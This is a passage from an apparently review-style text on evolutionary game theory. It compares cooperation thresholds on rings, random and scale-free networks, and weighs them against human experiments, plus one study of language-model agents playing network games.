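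2. The extra cooperator is worth b. The neighbour they are competing to replace gives both of them the same amount, so it makes no difference.
3. The cooperator pays c to each of its k neighbours, or kc in total.

The cooperator has the higher expected pay-off if b is greater than kc.

### The mean degree of neighbours

Konno (2010), in *A Condition for Cooperation in a Game on Complex Networks*, extended this argument to unequal degrees. The competitors for a place are always somebody's neighbours, and neighbours have more links than the average individual. In a network where neighbours' degrees are uncorrelated, someone with k links is k times as likely to be at the end of a given link as someone with one. The mean degree of neighbours is therefore the mean of the squared degrees divided by the mean degree, and the condition becomes

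b/c > ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩.

The threshold is z on a ring and z + 1 on a random network, where the variance of the degrees equals their mean. On a Barabási–Albert network, the continuum approximation used earlier gives m² ln N divided by 2m, or (z/4) ln N. The table compares these thresholds in a population of 10,000.

| Average degree | Ring | Random network | Barabási–Albert network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 9.2 |
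| 8 | 8 | 9 | 18.4 |
| 16 | 16 | 17 | 36.8 |

More links thus make cooperation harder on all three networks, without the initial rise in cooperation that Santos and Pacheco found on scale-free networks under strong selection. The disadvantage of the Barabási–Albert network also grows with population size. At z = 4, its threshold is 6.9 for 1,000 individuals and 13.8 for a million. Konno concludes that cooperation can never be favoured on an infinite scale-free network with an exponent of 3 or less.

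The 2024 baseline is equivalent to a donation game with b/c of about 6.3, which is above the ring's threshold of 4 but below the Barabási–Albert network's threshold of 9.2. Weak selection with death–birth updating therefore favours cooperation on the ring but not on the Barabási–Albert network, the reverse of the 2024 result under strong selection.

The threshold of 9.2 is an estimate. It would be between 12 and 16 under the more careful calculation of how unequal the degrees are, which gave a ratio between 3 and 4 at z = 4.

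### Why hubs lose their advantage

With total pay-offs, hubs can still earn more than everyone else under weak selection, but the second step of the hub argument fails because high earnings no longer make neighbours much more likely to copy a hub. Suppose w = 0.001 and an individual has two neighbours, a hub that earns 100 and someone who earns 2. The neighbours' fitnesses are 1.099 and 1.001, so the individual copies the hub with a probability of 52 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if it chose between them at random.

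A high pay-off does not help a hub keep its own strategy either, because under death–birth updating an individual ignores its own pay-off when it updates. A cooperating hub with 100 neighbours, 30 of whom defect, switches to defection in about 30 per cent of its updates.

A hub's many links still add to its costs. By Konno's argument, a cooperating competitor has on average one more cooperating neighbour than a defecting competitor, however many links they have. A hub with 100 links therefore loses 100c by cooperating and gains only b. Under strong selection, its neighbours would have copied it, and it would receive b from most of them.

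Li and colleagues point out that the theory requires selection to be so weak that even the pay-off of the individual with the most links is small compared with baseline fitness. In the simulations of mutation on Barabási–Albert networks, an individual copied the neighbour it had picked with probability 0.55 if that neighbour had earned 2 more than it had, and with probability 0.99 if the neighbour had earned 50 more. Copying was nearly random among individuals with few links, yet hubs kept most of their influence.

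### Who competes with whom

Both the change in updating rule and the strength of selection matter. Under the 2005 rule, an individual compares itself with one neighbour, so a cooperator competes with the individuals it helps. Under death–birth updating, a cooperator competes with the other neighbours of the individual being replaced, and these need not be its own neighbours.

*Dynamical heterogeneity reverses structural suppression of cooperation* (Wang, 2026) covers both cases with one rule. An individual looks at s randomly chosen neighbours and gives its own experience a weight θ between 0 and 1. The rule becomes death–birth updating when the individual looks at all its neighbours and θ is zero.

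For large networks on which everyone has degree k and looks at all neighbours, Wang's formula reduces to

b/c > k(1 + θ)/(1 − θ).

With four neighbours, the threshold is 4 when θ = 0, 6 when θ = 0.2 and 12 when θ = 0.5. If individuals look at only one neighbour and also consider their own pay-off, no benefit is large enough. With θ = 0.5, this is the pairwise rule that Pinheiro and colleagues used.

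So the ring's threshold of 4 comes from death–birth updating. If selection were weak but individuals still compared themselves with a single neighbour, rings would not favour cooperation either. Weak selection alone cannot explain the reversal between rings and scale-free networks.

### Costs per game and per individual

In 2013 Li and colleagues reached a different threshold from Konno's for the same game. They tracked the share of links that belong to cooperators instead of the share of individuals who cooperate. When a cooperator incurs a cost c for each neighbour, their condition for cooperation on a network with unequal degrees is that b/c exceeds the average degree. A Barabási–Albert network with z = 4 would then have the same threshold as a ring with the same average degree.

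Both derivations are approximations, and the simulations behind them do not establish how accurate they are on scale-free networks. Konno's simulations agreed well with the predicted threshold, but the scale-free networks had only 600 individuals and an exponent of 7.5, so their degrees were far more equal than those of a Barabási–Albert network. Ohtsuki and colleagues found that cooperators did less well on scale-free networks than their rule predicted. Li and colleagues suspect that this was partly because Ohtsuki's team ran too few simulations, and came closer to the prediction with ten times as many. In both derivations, unequal degrees do not lower the threshold when every game has a cost.

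In this theory, the first cooperator's chance of taking over depends strongly on where it appears. If pay-offs have no effect, a cooperator with k links takes over with probability k/(zN), so one with 200 links is 100 times as likely to succeed as one with two. Li and colleagues also found that unequal degrees weaken the effect of selection, whether it favours cooperators or defectors, so the outcome depends more on chance.

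Unequal degrees do help cooperation if a cooperator incurs the cost c only once, so that a hub's cost is no higher than any other node's, and its neighbours share a single benefit b. The threshold is then the harmonic mean of the degrees, one divided by the average of 1/k. On a ring with z = 4 this is still 4, but on a Barabási–Albert network with the same average degree the continuum approximation gives only about 3.

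### Pay-offs per contact and joined communities

Dividing pay-offs by degree also stops a hub's costs from growing with its number of links. Wang and colleagues divided pay-offs this way under death–birth updating. In their simulations of 100 individuals with an average of about four neighbours, the threshold was lowest when everyone had the same degree and highest on the scale-free network.

Their approximate formula suggests that this disadvantage is small and shrinks as the population grows. For networks whose links all have equal weight, it reduces to

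b/c > (N − 2η)/(N/z − 2η),

where η is the earlier measure of how unequal the degrees are, which is 1 when they are all equal. With 100 individuals and z = 4, the threshold is about 4.3 if all degrees are equal and 4.6 at their scale-free network's η of 2.07. With 10,000 individuals and an η of 2.3, the two differ by less than 0.01. In Konno's condition, which uses total pay-offs, the disadvantage grows with population size instead. However, Wang and colleagues tested their approximation only on networks of up to 100 individuals, so its predictions for large populations with very large hubs are uncertain.

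How hubs are connected can matter more than how unequal the degrees are. In *Conjoining uncooperative societies facilitates evolution of cooperation*, Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues (2018) studied star networks, each with one hub and its leaves, also with pay-offs per contact. A single star never favours cooperation, whatever the benefit. But two large stars of equal size, joined by a link between their hubs, favour cooperation once b/c exceeds 5/2.

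Competition for the hubs explains the difference. In a single star, only the leaves compete to replace the hub's strategy. They all have the same neighbour, so a cooperating leaf always earns c less than a defecting one. If two stars are linked, one full of cooperators and the other full of defectors, cooperation has the advantage at both hubs. When the defecting hub gives up its strategy, the cooperating hub, which earns nearly b − c, competes with leaves that earn nothing. When the cooperating hub gives up its strategy, its own leaves earn b − c, while the defecting hub earns almost nothing per contact.

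The threshold rises if the stars differ in size. If one star has α times as many leaves as the other, the threshold is (8 + α + 1/α)/4, or about 4.5 when α = 10. For many large stars whose hubs form a ring, the threshold falls to about 3/2. The average degree of that network is close to 2, but a plain ring, where everyone has two neighbours, has a higher threshold of 2. Very unequal degrees can therefore favour cooperation even under weak selection.

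Fotouhi and colleagues found a similar improvement when they joined pairs of scale-free networks by a single link. Every joined pair could favour cooperation at some benefit-to-cost ratio, even when neither network could do so alone, but the required ratios were still in the dozens. Each of four real friendship networks also had a lower threshold for cooperation than its communities had separately.

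### Weaker ties to hubs and better-informed hubs

Wang and colleagues weaken the ties between hubs by making each tie's strength inversely proportional to the product of the degrees at its two ends. The strength determines both how much a game counts and how likely one neighbour is to copy the other. Suppose someone has two neighbours, one with two links and one with 50. The strengths of the ties are proportional to 1/4 and 1/100, so the tie to the neighbour with two links has 96 per cent of the total strength.

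This favours cooperation because pairs of individuals with few links interact mostly with each other. If one copies the other's cooperation, each gets back much of the benefit it gives. In a karate club with 34 members and 77 links, the weighting lowered the predicted threshold from 7.35 to 3.68. Among about 30,000 artificial networks, the share that could favour cooperation at some benefit rose from 79 to 87 per cent. Unequal networks support cooperation well under this scheme because hubs lose most of their influence, which is the opposite of the 2005 mechanism.

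Wang keeps the ties equal and changes how individuals use information. On scale-free networks, the threshold for cooperation was lower when individuals with more links consulted more neighbours. Cooperation also did better when hubs gave more weight to their own experience than other individuals did, at least if the average weight was not too low. Neither pattern made much difference on regular networks.

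The second effect probably works like the slower updating of hubs in the model of Meng and colleagues, because a hub that relies on its own experience keeps its strategy for longer. But as Wang raised the weight that hubs gave to their own experience, the threshold first rose and then fell.

Wang describes the result as overturning the view that unequal networks inherently suppress cooperation. However, the main comparisons are between different ways of distributing information on the same kind of network. They show that a suitable distribution can lower the threshold on a scale-free network, but not that scale-free networks then do better than regular ones.

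Wang also looked for the pattern among about 465,000 software developers on GitHub, where people contribute to one another's projects. Hubs were the 5 per cent of developers with the most collaborators, and cooperation meant working on other people's projects. A hub's collaborators had an average cooperation score of 0.33 when the hub had not looked at their work that day and relied little on its own experience. The average was 0.54 when the hub had looked at their work that day and relied more on its own experience.

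When Wang compared hubs within the same group of projects and controlled for their number of collaborators and recent activity, only the hubs' reliance on their own experience remained a clear predictor. That measure was based partly on how often a developer rejected contributions from outsiders, so it may reflect how selective or well run a project is as well as how firmly the developer sticks to a strategy.

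## Whether people behave as the model assumes

Wang's data show how much people cooperated around hubs on GitHub, but not whether anyone copied more successful colleagues, which the 2005 mechanism requires. Experiments therefore need to test both whether people copy neighbours who earn more and whether they cooperate more on networks with hubs.

### A lattice against a network with hubs

*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment with 1,229 pupils aged 17 and 18 from 42 schools in Aragón, Spain. The researchers placed 625 pupils on a square lattice, where everyone had four neighbours, and the other 604 on a network where the number of neighbours ranged from 2 to 16 and followed a power law with an exponent of 2.7.

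In each round, players chose either to cooperate or to defect with all their neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 units each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and all other pay-offs were zero. This is the weak prisoner's dilemma with b = 1.43, close to the value of 1.4 at which everyone cooperated in simulations on Barabási–Albert networks. The players kept the same neighbours for 51 rounds, then played 59 more rounds as a control, with new neighbours in every round.

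On both networks, cooperation started at around 60 per cent, dropped quickly to about 40 per cent and then declined slowly to about 30 per cent. In the control, cooperation was low from the start, although this may partly reflect what the players had learned in the first part. Players with many neighbours cooperated about as often as the rest, but the power law implies that only about 17 players had ten or more neighbours.

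The players' choices depended on their neighbours' actions and their own previous move, a pattern called moody conditional cooperation. The table gives a player's chance of cooperating in the next round, calculated from the straight lines Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues fitted to the data.

| Player's last move | Network | If no neighbour cooperated | If all neighbours cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
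| Cooperated | Lattice | 46% | 58% |
| Cooperated | With hubs | 48% | 60% |
| Defected | Lattice | 35% | 20% |
| Defected | With hubs | 31% | 28% |

By contrast, the largest difference in earnings per link that players could see around them did not predict what they did next.

If people behave this way, the shape of the network hardly matters. If the share of cooperators among each person's neighbours matches the share in the whole population, the fitted lines imply that cooperation settles at about 37 per cent on the lattice and 38 per cent on the network with hubs. The number of neighbours does not enter the calculation. The final level in the experiment was lower, probably because some players gradually gave up cooperating altogether.

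Some of the same researchers had predicted the result in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012). In their model, a mixture of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators cooperated as much on very different networks as in a well-mixed population. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) explains the 2012 data differently, as a balance between self-interest and conformity.

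### What the players could see

The experiment is a weaker test of the 2005 mechanism than its size suggests, because players never saw how much hubs earned in total. The software rescaled neighbours' earnings to the viewer's number of neighbours, to hide how many neighbours each person had. In the tutorial's example, a player with two neighbours has earned 10 units, but a neighbour who has five sees 25.

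Suppose a cooperating hub has 16 neighbours, 12 of whom cooperate, and earns 84 units. A defector with two neighbours, of whom only the hub cooperates, earns 10. Under the 2005 rule, if the defector picked the hub, it would copy it with probability 74/160, or 0.46. But the screen shows the hub's earnings as 10.5. If the defector compared pay-offs per contact, it would copy the hub with probability 0.025.

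Simulations with pay-offs per contact on Barabási–Albert networks also produced very little cooperation at this level of temptation, so the low cooperation in the experiment does not contradict the results with total pay-offs. But the players seemed to ignore the earnings they did see, so it is far from certain that they would have copied hubs if they had seen the totals.

The hubs in the experiment were also fairly small. Their maximum degree was 16, about five times the average of 3.13. In the 2005 simulations, cooperation collapsed when the maximum degree fell below about 20, or five times the average.

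### Whether people copy neighbours who earn more

It is hard to tell from people's moves alone whether they are copying. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) analysed the decisions of 400 players on square lattices. About three quarters of the moves matched what the best-earning neighbour had done. But defection nearly always earned the most, so players who simply preferred to defect would have matched about as often.

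*Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, 2010) reported an earlier experiment that gave evidence against copying. In simulations where everyone copied the best-earning neighbour, almost everyone or almost nobody ended up cooperating, whereas cooperation in the experiment settled between these extremes.

In *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) tested copying directly by changing what players could see. Groups of 16, mostly students in Brussels, played 50 rounds on small lattices with four neighbours each. Players in five groups saw their neighbours' actions and earnings, while those in the other four saw only the actions. Two cooperators earned 5 points each and two defectors earned 1 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 6 and the cooperator got nothing. Rescaled so that R = 1 and P = 0, these payoffs give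 T = 1.25 and S = −0.25, slightly harsher than the 2024 baseline.

In both versions, cooperation started at about 50 per cent and fell to around 30 per cent within about ten rounds. But the players who saw earnings reacted more strongly to differences in pay-off. According to the fitted model, a player had about a 29 per cent chance of switching strategy when earnings were equal. With a difference of ten points, the chance rose to about 35 per cent if earnings were hidden and 44 per cent if they were visible.

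This is some evidence that people copy neighbours who earn more, although Grujić and Lenaerts note that seeing others earn more may simply have provoked an emotional reaction. The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the analysis treats 7,200 decisions from only 144 people in nine groups as independent.

Copying did not help cooperation in this experiment, because defectors earned more on average than cooperators. Everyone had four neighbours, so there were no hubs where a cooperator could earn more by playing more games.

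The 29 per cent chance of switching when pay-offs are equal also departs from the 2005 rule, which would make it zero. In the 2024 replication, far rarer random switches were enough to halve cooperation on Barabási–Albert networks.

### Stable cooperation on rings

Rand, Nowak and colleagues reported in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (2014) that fixed networks can sustain cooperation among people. Each player had k neighbours on a ring. Cooperating cost a player 10 units per neighbour and gave each neighbour 20, 40 or 60 units, so the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, was 2, 4 or 6. After each round, players saw their neighbours' choices and total earnings.

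In the first experiment, 109 students at Yale played 50 rounds with k = 2 and b/c = 6. Cooperation was stable when neighbours stayed the same, but declined when the players changed places every round.

In the second experiment, 1,163 people recruited online played games of 15 rounds, with each of the three ratios combined with k = 2, 4 and 6. Cooperation stabilised in the second half of the game when b/c was greater than k, the condition from the theory of weak selection, and continued to decline otherwise. When the condition held, cooperators also clustered together, and defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. Reshuffling the players made cooperation decline even when b/c was greater than k.

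These experiments test the effect of degree by varying the number of neighbours between sessions. Within a session, everyone had the same number, apart from small changes when someone dropped out. No player could earn more than the others by having more neighbours, so the results cannot show whether hubs help cooperation.

The online games run by Rand and colleagues raise a problem for the 2005 imitation rule. A donation game with b/c = 6 corresponds to T = 1.2 and S = −0.2, almost the same as the 2024 baseline. In simulations of that baseline, cooperation vanished on a ring with four neighbours, whereas Rand and colleagues report stable cooperation at b/c = 6 with four neighbours. The online games lasted only 15 rounds, but the contrast suggests that people were not copying by the 2005 rule.

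Rand and colleagues suggest that people may cooperate as long as doing so does not leave them worse off than if everyone defected. When b/c is greater than k, a single cooperating neighbour is enough to cover the cost. Hubs would need more cooperating neighbours. With b/c = 6, someone with four neighbours needs one cooperator, while someone with 16 needs three.

### Why the experiments disagree

Many earlier experiments may have found no effect of networks because b/c did not exceed k. Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, found no significant difference in contributions between five networks of 24 people, which ranged from separate cliques to a random network. Everyone had five neighbours, but Rand and colleagues calculated that the benefit was only about 2.7 times the cost.

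The large Spanish experiment did meet the condition, since its pay-offs are equivalent to a ratio of 5.67. Rand and colleagues object that it ran each network only once, which gives two independent observations, and that high-school pupils may have experimented more than older players. Neither objection applies to Grujić and Lenaerts, who had nine groups of players with an average age of 24. Their pay-offs were equivalent to a ratio of 5 with four neighbours, but cooperation was only 30 to 40 per cent.

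Spontaneous strategy changes may account for part of the disagreement. When Rand and colleagues' condition held, cooperators surrounded by cooperators still switched to defection 5.1 per cent of the time. At that rate, the theory requires a ratio of at least 4.99 for four neighbours, instead of the 4 required without spontaneous changes. The ratio in the Brussels game was therefore right at the minimum, and more frequent spontaneous switching would have raised the minimum above it.

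A small group of experiments thus supports the condition on rings, but it does not predict cooperation reliably on other networks.

### Hubs and coordination in other experiments

A more recent experiment did find that hubs can matter, although it studied fairness rather than cooperation. In *Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2025) used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a share of a sum and neither player gets anything if the responder refuses. Each group had 24 proposers and 24 responders, who first played with random partners. The researchers identified the six responders who demanded the most during this stage, then placed everyone on a fixed network.

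Offers were lowest when all players had four neighbours. They were highest, at 47.9 per cent of the sum on average, when the six demanding responders each had seven neighbours and the other responders had three. Offers were lower when the demanding responders were placed in positions with three neighbours on the same network.

The hubs achieved this by being demanding, which made low offers unprofitable for seven proposers at once, rather than by earning more and being copied. Over 90 per cent of proposers made offers close to the most profitable reply to what their neighbours had accepted in the previous round. In the prisoner's dilemma, a hub that must use the same action against everyone cannot punish a single defector in this way, and defection is always the most profitable reply.

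In a stag hunt, people can sustain cooperation without copying anyone, by choosing the most profitable response to their neighbours' last moves. With the pay-offs of Rousseau's hunters, they cooperate if more than half their neighbours cooperated in the last round. A hub would then have influence because it has many neighbours, whatever it earns. None of the experiments above tests this. Cassar's experiments, published in 2007, covered coordination as well as cooperation, but they used local, random and small-world networks, which lack large hubs.

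The evidence on average degree is also mixed. *Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior* (2025) uses people's responses in an experiment to estimate that cooperation rises with the average degree z. To a first approximation, the share of cooperators is 0.306 + 0.0059z, or 33 per cent at z = 4 and 40 per cent at z = 16. Rand and colleagues, however, found that more neighbours made cooperation harder to sustain. The two results need not conflict, because the formula assumes that each extra cooperating neighbour encourages a person by the same amount, however many neighbours that person has.

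Language models have also played such games, but not by copying pay-offs. In *NetworkGames*, Qiu (2025) placed 50 language-model agents with assigned personalities on a Barabási–Albert network. Cooperation was 67.5 per cent when the five agents with the most links had a "pro-social" personality and 28.0 per cent when they had a "rational" one. The agents knew their neighbours' actions and personalities but not their earnings, so the result came from the assigned personalities. The degree formula for these networks implies that about half of all links involve at least one of those five agents, so much of the difference probably comes from their own games. With personalities assigned at random, cooperation was lower on the scale-free network than on a regular one. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* adapted the ring experiments of Rand and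 colleagues and found no stabilising effect of fixed neighbours.

### Small networks, short sessions and slow imitation

Defenders of the model can argue that the experiments were too small and too short. In the Spanish experiment, the small hubs and the single run on each network are more serious limitations than size alone, since cooperation also dominated in simulations with only 128 individuals.

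The length of play matters more. The 2005 simulations ran for 10,000 generations before anyone measured cooperation, while the Spanish players kept their neighbours for only 51 rounds. In the earlier example of two linked hubs, the defecting hub took 79 generations on average to copy the cooperating one, so it would have had slightly less than an even chance of doing so in 51 rounds. An hour-long session may therefore cover only the early phase, when defectors tend to gain ground.

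More rounds would help only if people eventually began to copy successful cooperators. The Spanish data show no sign of this, as the number of players who rarely cooperated kept growing. The review *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* suggests that people may learn the benefits of free-riding from others, which would erode cooperation on any network. It also suggests that the number and position of the first cooperators may explain the mismatch with theory. Too few initial cooperators probably does not explain the Spanish result, because about 60 per cent of players cooperated in the first round, more than in the 2005 simulations.

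Imitation may also work more slowly outside the laboratory. Someone might adopt a colleague's way of working after watching it succeed for months, but react to the last move when a game allows only 20 seconds per decision. *Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior* makes a related distinction between quick responses in cooperation experiments and the slower spread of unfamiliar or difficult practices, which people often resist until several contacts have adopted them. This slower spread depends on how many contacts have adopted a practice rather than on how much they earn, so it would not necessarily give high-earning hubs the influence they have in the model.

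Traulsen and Glynatsi (2023), in *The future of theoretical evolutionary game theory*, warn against comparing cooperation levels in experiments and simulations without also comparing how individuals change their strategies. By that standard, the low cooperation among the Spanish pupils does not refute the 2005 mechanism. High cooperation around a real hub would also not be evidence for the mechanism unless people there were shown to copy those who earn more.
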